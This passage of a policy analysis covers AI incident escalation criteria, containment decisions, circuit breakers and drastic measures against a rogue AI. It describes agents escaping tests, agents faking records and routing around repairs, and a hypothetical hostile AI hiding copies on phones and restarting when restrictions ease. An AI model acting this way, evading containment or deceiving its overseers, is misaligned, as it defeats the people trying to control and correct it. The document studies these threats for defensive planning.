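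3. Does a condition for immediate escalation apply? There are three: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the weights of a dangerous model have left the developer's control and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer lacks a confirmed ability to correct or shut down the system. No evidence of harm is necessary.
4. Is the incident part of a wider pattern? If recent incidents share a root cause, the assessor treats them as one and combines the harm.
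5. Has serious harm occurred? The assessor checks whether the harm belongs to a recognised category, such as physical injury, financial loss or damage to privacy, and then rates it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Level 4 or 5 in any category leads to escalation.
6. Does the incident's spread call for international coordination? Confirmed harm in two or more countries leads to escalation. If harm is still spreading across a border, the case is escalated when another country must help to contain it or when the harm is irreversible. Otherwise it is an alert.
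7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? This covers incidents that have stopped spreading but leave lasting damage.
8. Does a near miss reveal a wider danger? The result is an alert if the harm could have reached level 4 or 5 and the same fault could affect other developers or countries. Otherwise the assessor discards the case.

Gomez and colleagues left intent off the list because responders can rarely establish early on whether an incident was deliberate, and they do not need to know this to decide whether other countries should help. Requesting help therefore does not imply an accusation. In the invented case, the two governments could start working together before they agreed on whether the break-in was an accident.

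The order matters in the variant where the agent enters 11 firms. At hour 2, the developer has confirmed that the agent is no longer running, so no condition for immediate escalation seems to apply. On day 2, the developer's knowledge of its own control turns out to be incomplete, because nobody knows whether the agent left a program behind on any of the firms' machines. The developer can no longer confirm that it can shut everything down, so the incident goes straight to escalation even though the harm has not grown.

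The sixth criterion is broad because it has no minimum severity. If a shopping agent overcharges one customer in France and another in Belgium, it has caused confirmed harm in two countries, and a literal reading of the rule would call for international coordination. A small threshold for harm or a test of whether cooperation would help could prevent this. The assessor also has to ask whether the affected country can cope, but the published decision rule has no instructions for using the answer.

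### Measuring what cannot be undone

Gomez and colleagues ask four separate questions about irreversible harm: whether anyone can stop the process, whether its owner can regain control, whether engineers can restore the earlier technical state, and whether society can return to its earlier condition. The answers can differ, since a company may stop a system from causing new harm and still be unable to direct it.

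They measure the share of the change that nobody can recover with a number D, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (completely irreversible). It is part of a formula for the total impairment:

I = (C × N × D) + Cᵣ

C is the baseline cost for each affected person or organisation, N is the number affected, and Cᵣ is the cost of reaching a new working state. Suppose a faulty agent corrupts records at 50 firms, at a baseline cost of $40,000 each, and building a replacement system costs $300,000. The total is $500,000 if a tenth of the change is permanent and $2.3 million if all of it is.

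In the first hours, assessors use only the highest value of D that fits the evidence in the first report, rather than calculating the whole formula, and lower it as they learn more. They start high because a low rating given too early can rule out responses that will not be available later. If the owner cannot regain control, D is automatically 1 for technical and social recovery, because both depend on control.

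With this caution, the answer to "Is any of the harm irreversible?" will nearly always be yes in the first hours, because almost any incident could have some permanent result. Nobody can make an intruder forget a file it has read, for example. It is more useful to ask whether the irreversible harm affects other countries, though the country where the incident happened may not know enough about its neighbours to answer.

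### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the criteria by applying them to ten documented incidents and to variants with one detail changed at a time. Five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

| Incident | Outcome | Difficulty it presents |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Few, because the event was severe and the AI's role was traceable |
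| Thousands of people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent, including minors | Escalate | Each image is a small part of the total harm |
| Researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, the platform for AI agents | Alert | The possible harm was much greater than the actual harm |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | No single event began the harm |
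| A coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer | Alert | Nobody had identified the operator or the model |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
| Israel's armed forces reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | The system was military |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI could have helped to detect the danger but did not cause it |
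| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign | Escalate | The evidence lay outside developers' systems |
| The pro-Kremlin Pravda network published disinformation for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate | No single company could repair all the affected models |

The criteria worked best for incidents with a clear beginning, severe harm and an obvious role for AI. The ten cases show where the criteria are hard to apply, but they cannot show how often the criteria would be right in practice. The team chose the cases to cover different risks and awkward situations, and there was no independent record of the correct answer for each. Other assessors might also have made different judgements.

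The framework's written rules exclude no field, but the test discarded the targeting systems because they were military. Gomez and colleagues estimated the severity at level 5, which would otherwise have led to escalation, so the result under the written rules should be six escalations, two alerts and two discards. They suggest that assessors could refer military cases to another body, which would at least keep a record of them.

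The rule for immediate escalation depends on whether the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene. In the coding agent case, the operator and the model were both unknown, so nobody had confirmed such an ability, and a literal reader could have chosen escalation over an alert. The word "confirmed" makes the rule cautious, but it also means that any incident with an anonymous agent could qualify for international escalation.

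### The discarded ricin plot

The ricin case raises the question of what to do when the possible harm is extreme and the role of AI is unknown. The accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology, so he may not have needed a chatbot's help. If officials treated every poison plot as an AI incident because the suspect might have used a chatbot, AI specialists would spend much of their time on ordinary crimes.

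But under the first criterion of Gomez and colleagues, a case in which AI involvement is unclear should stay open while people look for evidence. Discarding it is hard to justify under that rule unless the assessor is fairly confident that AI played no part. A single fact could also move the case from one end of the scale to the other. If the suspect's chat history showed that a model had given him expert-level help, the criteria would require immediate escalation, even though the police had stopped the plot and nobody was hurt.

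The police know who the suspect is but may not know which chatbots he used, while the developer may have the conversations but no reason to connect an account with an arrest. It would therefore be better to mark the case "pending" than "discard", with a named person responsible for asking the developer and a date for closing the case if nothing turns up.

### Severity scores and possible harm

The exposed Moltbook database scored 2 or 3 for severity because the researchers who found it reported it and the platform secured it within hours. Gomez and colleagues estimated that the harm could have reached level 4 or 5 if criminals had exploited the database, which gave access to agents with permission to handle money. The severity scale did not count this potential harm because its designers meant it for classifying past harm.

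The final criterion, on near misses, corrected this by producing an alert. The low score is also worth keeping, since responders need to know that nobody had lost money. They would learn more from separate scores for actual and plausible harm than from a severity raised to 4 because of something that did not happen.

In a near miss, an agent may fail to cause damage because a safeguard stopped it or because it happened to choose an empty server. Only the first case is evidence that other companies with the same safeguard may be safe. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish the two.

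A score can also stay too low because the scale does not account for who is harmed. Sexualised images of children are legally different from those of adults, and a chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to someone with psychosis. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental distress, but the severity scales do not use this information. Gomez and colleagues propose adjusting the score for vulnerable groups. They do not say by how much, and deciding that would involve judging whose harm deserves more attention.

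### The World Health Organization's always-notify list

The conditions for immediate escalation are based partly on the International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of disease outbreaks. As Gomez and colleagues explain, countries must report any case of smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS or a new type of human influenza, however mild it seems. For other events, officials consider factors such as the risk of international spread when deciding whether to notify WHO. They do not have to confirm the cause first, and the same rules apply to natural and deliberate outbreaks.

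A fixed list saves time because nobody has to argue about whether one case of smallpox is serious enough to report. It also protects officials who report, since the rule gives them no choice. The same approach suits the theft of a powerful model's weights, because the developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation, and waiting for the thieves to cause harm would gain little.

The list is harder to apply to AI because there is no repeatable test for whether a chatbot's answer amounted to "expert-level assistance" or whether a stolen model would give criminals significant help. With smallpox, one laboratory can test a sample and another can repeat the test. A usable list for AI would need observable substitutes that experts had agreed on in advance. For model theft, the substitute could be any unexplained transfer of a complete model above a stated capability level. New capabilities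 would make parts of such a list obsolete, so Gomez and colleagues recommend regular reviews.

### Grouping related incidents

Some harms become visible only when somebody adds up many small events. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to group computer incidents that share a root cause within a rolling six-month period, and to compare their combined effect with the threshold for a major incident. One of the limits is a financial loss of €100,000. Four outages in that period with the same root cause, costing €30,000 each, would individually fall below this limit but together exceed it, at €120,000.

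Gomez and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI with different periods for different causes:

- about 30 days when incidents share a technical component, such as a model, dataset or cloud service
- about 60 days when different systems are used in a similar way or with similar people
- about 90 days when different models independently develop the same behaviour

The longer periods allow for the time needed to collect reports from several companies. The rule can still fail when an incident is detected late. An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, and other OpenAI agents reached Hugging Face's production systems 23 days later, a gap that fits within any of the three periods. But an assessor who started in mid-August, soon after OpenAI recorded the Medicare case, and looked back 30 days would have found neither incident. Measuring the time between the two incidents, instead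 of counting back from the day of the assessment, would avoid this problem.

To add up harm, the assessor also needs the number of people affected and the money lost, and must count each victim only once. Severity levels cannot simply be added together, and ten incidents at level 2 do not necessarily amount to one at level 4. At the peak, Grok users produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. No single image reached the threshold, but their combined harm did, and the case escalated at the framework's severity stage.

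Psychological harm is less suited to grouping. OpenAI disclosed that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors such as mania, psychosis or suicidal thoughts. It is nearly impossible to tell from one person's conversations whether they would have become ill without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing rates of harm with a normal baseline and reporting any spike or sustained increase. But developers hold most of the data, and without a common baseline each can decide for itself what is normal.

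Even complete data from developers would not have covered some of the ten cases. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign, which produced no signal in any AI company's systems. A body that groups incidents would need contacts in those fields as well as a database of company reports.

### False alarms and missed incidents

A broad trigger catches more dangerous incidents but also produces more false alarms. In an invented example, companies notice 1,000 suspicious events in a year, and ten of them need international help.

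| | Narrow trigger: confirmed harm | Broad trigger: dangerous event |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases caught | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 29% | 8% |

The broad trigger catches five more real cases at the price of 89 more false alarms, or about 18 for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the probability that an incident needs help, F the cost of a false alarm and L the extra harm from not asking in time, escalation has the lower expected cost when:

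p > F ÷ (F + L)

Suppose a false alarm costs $100,000 in officials' time and disruption. If delay would add $900,000 in harm, escalation is justified when the probability of a real incident exceeds 10%. If delay would add $50 million, a probability of just 0.2% is enough. This supports immediate triggers for stolen weights and biological weapons, where waiting could cause extreme harm. Not every suspicious log entry warrants the same treatment, because in most cases delay would add little harm.

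The calculation treats each alarm as separate, but officials have limited time. If 108 alarms exhaust them and they follow up only half, the broad trigger will lead to action in four or five real cases. The narrow trigger leads to action in four, with far less work. Gomez and colleagues similarly warn that escalating cases with little evidence of AI involvement can reduce confidence in the whole process, while waiting for better evidence can allow avoidable harm to spread.

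Alerts are useful because they take less effort than a full escalation. In the invented case, an alert could prompt other companies to check their logs for one address, without anyone having to call ministers or assemble an international team. If the checks find nothing, little effort has been wasted. The threshold for sending an alert can therefore be low, as long as recipients know that it is a request to check and not a finding that they are in danger.

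Clear wording would reduce both kinds of mistake. The EU's wording on breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights may take a lawyer days to apply, and a cautious company could report events that another would not. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance and testing them on realistic cases. A substitute can also be too narrow, so officials would still need some discretion to report events that a rule was meant to cover but its wording leaves out.

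### Emergency thresholds since 2025

In July 2025, RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks had no common approach to escalation, and experts had not agreed on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. RAND recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who speak up. It also recommended that developers set clear escalation procedures and practise them.

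California has since adopted part of this. Besides the reporting deadlines, the California Legislature banned retaliation against staff who handle safety risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and tell them each month what the company has done in response. RAND's advice on escalation procedures has taken effect more slowly. It was only after the July incident that OpenAI planned clearer rules on who may stop a test.

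A duty to report incidents does not establish when an emergency response should begin. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it does not specify which reports should lead officials to warn the public, ask a cloud provider to cut off a system or seek help from abroad. Its 24-hour rule comes closest to setting such a threshold, because it applies when danger is imminent and requires reporting to an authority that may be able to act. But the rule covers only risks of death and serious physical injury, so it might not apply to an agent that was about to disable thousands of companies' computers.

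Gomez and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that there were no operational criteria for moving an AI incident from national handling to international coordination. Their framework is a detailed proposal for such criteria, and the warning levels published the same year offer another way to describe growing danger. Neither assigns the decision to a particular institution. A government that adopted the eight criteria would still have to name the official who applies them, the foreign counterpart to contact, and the measures both may take before they know the cause.

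## Choosing a response while the cause is uncertain

Escalation criteria determine whom to call, but someone must also decide what to do about the system itself, usually before anyone knows the cause. Suppose a cloud provider finds programs copying themselves between its customers' servers. They may come from an agent that has escaped from a developer's test, or from a customer's faulty backup software. The provider can suspend service across the whole region for a day, or wait until its engineers have examined one of the programs.

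### Acting now or waiting for evidence

Suspending the region would cost $50 million. If an agent is spreading and nobody intervenes, it will do $2 billion of damage, and an immediate suspension would prevent 80% of that. The engineers estimate a 5% chance that an agent has escaped.

Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss if the threat is real and nobody acts, e the share of that loss that acting prevents, and p the probability that the threat is real. Acting is better on average than doing nothing when:

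p > C ÷ (e × L)

The threshold is $50 million ÷ (0.8 × $2 billion), or about 3%. The engineers' estimate is higher, so the provider should act, even though in 19 out of 20 such cases it will disrupt its customers because of a backup program. On average, acting prevents $80 million of damage at a cost of $50 million, a gain of $30 million.

Waiting saves the $50 million if the alarm is false, but it gives a real agent time to spread, so a late suspension prevents less damage. If the examination shows for certain whether the alarm is real, waiting gains p × (e × L − C) on average, where e is now the smaller share of the damage that a late suspension prevents. If that share is 50%, the average gain is $47.5 million, which is better than acting at once. If it is 30%, the gain is $27.5 million, and acting at once is slightly better. The two choices are equal at 32.5%.

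Real evidence is worth less than this because it can be wrong. Suppose the examination detects an escaped agent 80% of the time and wrongly flags backup software as an agent 10% of the time. Even if a late suspension prevents half the damage, the gain from waiting falls to about $33 million. If the examination detects only 70% of escaped agents, the gain is $28.5 million, and the provider would do better to act immediately.

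Sometimes waiting produces no useful evidence. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional company whose new model generally behaves like a helpful assistant. The model's evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. Repeating the same tests for another week would take time without helping them decide.

The provider may also have a cheaper option. Suppose it can stop all copying between accounts for a few hours at a cost of $2 million, so that a later suspension would be as effective as an immediate one.

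| Choice | Damage prevented by suspending the region | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend now | 80% | $30 million |
| Wait for a certain answer, slow spread | 50% | $47.5 million |
| Wait for a certain answer, fast spread | 30% | $27.5 million |
| Wait for an answer that recognises 80% of agents, slow spread | 50% | $33 million |
| Stop copying, then wait for the same imperfect answer | 80% | $55 million |

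Stopping the copying is the best choice, even with imperfect evidence, because it gains time and has few drawbacks. Officials in exercises look for similar no-regret actions, which are worth taking whichever explanation proves true.

### When the possible loss is catastrophic

The rule becomes hard to use when L is enormous. If L is the $550 trillion that Apollo Research assigned to human extinction, the threshold for a $50 million suspension falls to about one in nine million. No engineer can tell a probability of one in a million from one in a hundred million. A provider that applied the rule literally would suspend the region over almost any odd log entry, and a thousand such suspensions would cost $50 billion.

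An average also treats a small chance of an immense loss as equal to a smaller loss that is certain. A company that makes many gambles can offset an occasional bad result with later gains, but nothing could offset human extinction. Governments therefore have reason to take stronger precautions against irreversible losses than an average would justify. They could limit the downsides of this caution by using minor, reversible measures for weak alarms and requiring stronger evidence for measures that would do lasting harm.

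### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases the choice of measure on the kind of incident. He uses the International AI Safety Report's strict definition of loss of control. He sets aside scenarios in which regaining control is impossible, since no response would help once they had begun, and divides the rest, in which regaining control is extremely costly, into two types.

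In an accidental loss of control, no system is trying to defeat the people in charge of it. Several agents may interact too fast for anyone to intervene, or compete for electricity or money until the supply runs out. Breaking the connections that drive such a process usually stops it. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic interruptions that companies and governments prepare beforehand and can reset quickly.

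In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to responders' actions. For this case he recommends a graduated response in which officials deliberately authorise each step, at progressively higher levels of government, and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. He takes this structure from nuclear strategy's escalation ladders, but uses it mainly to keep measures proportionate and properly authorised.

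Three classes describe how much disruption the response involves:

| Class | Accidental incident: circuit breakers | Adversarial incident: graduated response |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restriction of critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, closed test environments, points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools that work against the intruder |
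| 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, coordinated international action |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects, to prevent an existential disaster |

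A Class 0 shutdown is roughly equivalent to closing one data centre. Gruetzemacher expects the next step up to be much larger, because a system that has spread outside one data centre has probably spread to many. He considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. A Class 2 shutdown should require extremely high confidence and approval from the highest political authority. But he concedes that this confidence may not come quickly, so the evidence needed to justify the shutdown could arrive too late for it to help.

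His rule is to move up a class when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage containment would cause. The act-or-wait formula shows that this is too simple. If the probability is 5% and the measure would prevent 80% of the loss, the possible loss has to be 25 times the cost of acting. The rule also doesn't specify whether officials should count damage already done or damage still to come, and only damage still to come can justify a new measure. The copying agent in the earlier example had cost its victims only $20,000 when it was easiest to stop.

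Containment stops the harm but may not remove its source. If officials restore the network while a hostile system survives on it, they are back where they were before the shutdown. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides copies of itself on phones and home computers, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system when reports suggest that restrictions are easing. He admits that a model spread over such devices would need excessive computing power and run slowly, so this may never be practical. The simpler danger is that engineers switch a data centre back on and a copy on its disks starts up too.

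### When responders do not know which type they face

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. He acknowledges that recognising the type of an incident is very important but does not explain how to do it. This is the main difficulty in using his advice, because responders have to choose between a quick reset and long containment before they know what type of incident they face.

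The July attack on Hugging Face shows how adversarial and accidental incidents can overlap. The agents' unauthorised coordination and faked records suggest an adversary, but METR's conclusion that they were mainly trying to understand a scoring program makes the attack look more like an accident of design. One of Gruetzemacher's accidental scenarios involves AI systems whose coordination resembles hostile action but arises from complexity. Classifying the attack by motive would have been uncertain even after the investigation.

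Early on, OpenAI quickly repaired and restarted the software service that the agents had abused, a response that resembled a circuit breaker. The reset would have been reasonable if only the service had been at fault, but the agents' behaviour had not changed, and they soon found another route.

Responders can learn about the cause by closing one route and watching whether the activity moves to another. If it does, they should treat it as adversarial whatever its motive, since the next repair may fail in the same way. If the activity stops, they have learned less, because a hostile system that is waiting would look the same as an accident that has ended.

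Responders may learn the motive for an attack very late. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players advise the American president during a global cyberattack. According to RAND, they don't learn until the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible, and even then the agents' motives are unknown.

A sensible default is to stop the system automatically within seconds, as responders would in an accident, but restart it only with evidence and a named person's approval, as they would after an adversarial incident. This would prolong the outage unnecessarily if the incident was accidental, but would avoid giving the system another chance to cause harm if it was adversarial.

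An exception to this default is when an agent has copied itself to an unknown number of places. Cutting off the first copy may alert the others, so responders may want to watch quietly until they can cut off all the copies at once. Any spread during that time is a reason not to wait, and if responders cannot measure it, they should watch only briefly.

### Trading halts as a working circuit breaker

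American stock markets have used circuit breakers since 1988, the year after a severe crash. The SEC's investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers* gives the current levels, which depend on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close:

- A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m.
- A fall of 13% stops trading for another 15 minutes, under the same time limit.
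- A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day, whatever the time.

Each share also has its own circuit breaker. Trades must take place within a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not return within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

The trigger levels for stock market circuit breakers took decades to settle. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), regulators first defined them as a fall of a fixed number of points in the Dow Jones index. By October 1997, when a breaker first stopped trading, prices had risen so much that the 350-point trigger was a fall of only 4.5%. Regulators then changed the levels to falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. In the Flash Crash of 2010 the market fell by 9%, just short of the first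 level, and in 2012 regulators lowered the levels to those used now. A trigger for AI incidents would probably go out of date faster, because the systems it covers change every few months.

The new levels had their first real test in March 2020, when the 7% breaker stopped trading on four days. Each time, the exchanges opened a conference call with regulators before the market reached the trigger and kept it open until every share was trading again. Trading in more than 9,000 shares stopped on time. The exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades in options (contracts to buy or sell at an agreed price) that went through after the halts had begun.

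The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker than the evidence that they worked mechanically. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that they had reduced volatility without causing harm. WFE, the industry body for exchanges, found that share prices stabilised after trading resumed and that traders had not rushed to sell as a halt approached. The SEC agreed that the halts did not appear to have caused harm, but called the evidence on volatility inconclusive. No one can observe how the same days would have gone without a halt.

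China's circuit breaker failed in its first week. It paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after 7%. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that the main index fell 7% on both Monday and Thursday, and that the regulator suspended the system because its negative effect had outweighed the positive. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American levels. Investors who expected the market to close soon may have had a reason to sell while they could, although the regulator did not blame the breaker for most of the fall. The comparable risk for AI systems is that thresholds are so close together that a short pause leads almost automatically to a shutdown.

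Stock exchanges have advantages that AI developers lack. They share a public index, have agreed on which movements in it trigger a halt, and can stop trading on all their markets together. AI incidents have no common index, so a developer's breaker would have to rely on a local signal, such as the firewall alert suggested for the invented case. Such a breaker could have stopped OpenAI's agents on 8 July, three days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems.

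The rules for maintaining the market circuit breakers are as useful as the levels that trigger them. Exchanges must test the breakers with their members at least once a year, report within six months after any halt, and review the breakers when the market falls by 5%. A 5% fall does not halt trading, so the last rule makes exchanges study near misses.

### Drastic measures against a global threat

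The measures at the top of Gruetzemacher's scale have worldwide effects. Vermeer (2025) assessed three of them for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed that a hostile AI system had spread or was about to spread globally, that it threatened catastrophe, and that the United States had to act alone at short notice.

The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground so that their electromagnetic pulses destroy electronics. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary walls would protect many computers, and data centres might be among the best shielded. The pulses could destroy the power grid that people would need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could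 also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

A global internet shutdown could take several forms:

- The largest network companies could withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might build routes of its own.
- The organisations that run the root of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, could switch off its servers. Nine of the 12 are based in the United States. Stored copies would keep most of the system working for about a day, and software can use numerical addresses directly.
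- Workers could disconnect the exchange points and undersea cables that carry most traffic. There are more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 existing or planned cables. Cutting off the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other paths.

Each method would interrupt payments, emergency services and the control of industrial equipment. None would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied, and people would have to organise that removal without the internet.

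The third option is to release other AI tools against the hostile AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power it needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete it. Vermeer considers these relatively more likely to work, but neither exists yet. A hunter with enough freedom to defeat an uncontrolled AI might itself escape control.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to solve the problem reliably, and that governments should put more effort into prevention and into agreeing on plans with one another beforehand. The act-or-wait formula supports his caution, because doubts about whether a drastic measure would work can matter as much as doubts about the threat. Suppose a shutdown costs $10 trillion and the possible loss is $550 trillion. A shutdown that would prevent 80% of the loss is worthwhile if the threat's probability is above about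 2%, but if it would prevent only 5%, the threshold rises to about 36%.

Partial measures may still be useful. Gruetzemacher points out that responders can disrupt a system without shutting down the whole internet, and he would save the hunting tools for removing a threat that others had already contained. Vermeer's findings give no reason to avoid local options, such as dividing a network or cutting power to a data centre, because he deliberately excluded them. He suggests cutting power to particular data centres as a less harmful choice when authorities know their target.

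### Who can order containment

The organisation with the technical means to contain an incident may not have the authority, and may not suffer most of the damage.

| Actor | What it can do directly | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop its own tests, withdraw a model, cancel its access keys | Cannot recall stolen or openly released copies |
| Cloud provider | Suspend servers and accounts, if its contracts or the law allow it | Often cannot tell what a customer's programs are doing |
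| Network operator | Block traffic or withdraw its own routes | Traffic can go through other operators |
| National government | Order companies in its territory to act, where it has legal power | Cannot give orders abroad, and may hear about the incident late |

The developer's authority to act is especially important because reporting deadlines allow officials to be told late. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident even when there is an imminent danger to life. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the EU's voluntary code allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. An official who first hears of an incident through such a report will usually do so after the first containment decision. The engineer on duty therefore needs standing permission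 to stop a system without approval from an executive, who may be unavailable.

Cloud providers can act almost as fast but may have too little reason to do so. In the earlier example, the provider pays the full $50 million for suspending the region. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, the probability of an escaped agent at which it would suspend the region rises from 3% to 31%. At 5%, it would leave the region running, even though suspending it would be better overall. A government could correct this incentive by sharing the cost of precautionary suspensions, or by protecting providers from customers' claims when they act on specified evidence.

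Public authority is least clear for measures that affect many companies. Gruetzemacher says that countries should prepare circuit breakers, including a regulator's power to order AI shutdowns across whole sectors, and that escalatory measures need authorisation at the national security level. Wasil and colleagues found in 2024 that the American government needed to clarify which agencies were responsible in an AI emergency, because its effects could cross departmental boundaries. They recommended an AI emergency unit, a hotline with specialist staff, regular drills, and plans that specify what would trigger them.

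A useful law would specify which official may order each measure, what evidence is required, which companies must comply and who acts if the official is unreachable. It would also let companies challenge an order quickly after obeying it. Without such rules, officials may hesitate to use a general emergency power, or use it more broadly than the incident requires.

China has more of the administrative structure. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and set out procedures for each phase of an emergency, from prevention to recovery.

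*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, first published in 2025, proposes adding capability thresholds to this system. Regulators would require developers to test for catastrophic risks at set intervals and to adopt if-then commitments based on the results. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is already similar. Under it, a model that approaches a "yellow line" receives extra oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" can face limits on further development or release.

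The proposal mainly concerns prevention and monitoring. Its own analogy is to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. It would give officials earlier warnings and agreed precautions, but a rule for testing models does not determine who may disconnect a cloud region once an agent is spreading through it.

No national law solves the problem of an AI system that runs in several countries. Gruetzemacher argues that a government facing such a system would have to get other governments' cooperation or violate their sovereignty. Prior agreements could at least name a contact in each country who can order a particular server shut down at night.

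### Deciding when to end the response

Deciding when to end a response carries its own risks. The incident can resume if responders restart systems too early, but waiting too long prolongs the disruption to hospitals, companies and households when the danger may already have passed.

The same reasoning used at the start applies to deciding when to restart. Suppose a shutdown costs $10 million a day and a relapse would cost $1 billion. Another day of checks is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a relapse by more than one percentage point. If the first day lowers that chance from 20% to 8%, the second to 4% and the third to 3.5%, responders should restart after the second day.

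Responders cannot assume that a quiet day makes a hostile system less likely, because one that is waiting for the network to return produces no more activity than an accident that has ended. They learn more by searching machines, replacing credentials and starting a few systems in isolation to see what they do. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting in a "safe mode" with limited functions until checks are complete. For extreme cases, he considers replacing all the computers and network equipment, which would give nearly complete confidence at a cost few governments would accept.

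For the invented break-in at 11 firms, the conditions for resuming the test might be:

- the developer has explained how the agent left its network and has blocked that route
- all 11 firms have searched their machines and replaced the stolen passwords
- a limited test with the new barriers has run without an outside connection
- someone who does not depend on the test's results has approved the restart

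The second condition requires the victims' agreement, so the developer cannot declare the incident over using only its own logs. The last condition guards against pressure from a team that wants its results.

Emergency orders also need a time limit, because officials may keep powers that have become convenient. But if an order expired automatically, a dangerous system would be allowed to restart by default. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to leave systems disconnected if the breakers fail, and the same principle can apply to legal orders. An order could have a fixed review date, when the responsible official must either renew it with published reasons or approve a staged restart. This would limit officials' power without ending containment automatically.

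## How rival states may react, and how they can warn each other

When an incident crosses the border between two rival states, the affected government has to judge intent, often before anyone can confirm the cause. In the invented case, a spy preparing for war might have read the same files, because shipping records show what a country is moving and where. In the variant with 11 victims, the developer might hand over its log to prove its innocence, but foreign investigators could take the gap left when the disk filled up as a sign that someone had removed evidence.

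Defensive steps can make rival states more suspicious of each other. Suppose the developer's government fears retaliation, so it puts its cyber-defence units on alert and tells power companies to block traffic from the other country. These are sensible precautions for an innocent government, but a government about to launch a larger attack would take them too. The foreign government sees the preparations and alerts its own units, which seems to confirm the first government's fears. Meanwhile, the developer's lawyers refuse to share details of an unreleased model to protect trade secrets, which looks to the foreign government like a cover-up.

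The United States and China have no established way to stop such a spiral. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

AI can also mislead a government about what its rival is doing. In the spring of 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report claimed that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN reported this account, citing four sources, and Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景*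 (2026) relays it in Chinese. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter. If the boarding had gone ahead, it would have been a deliberate act based on a false belief, and Beijing would have had little reason to treat it as an accident.

### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects

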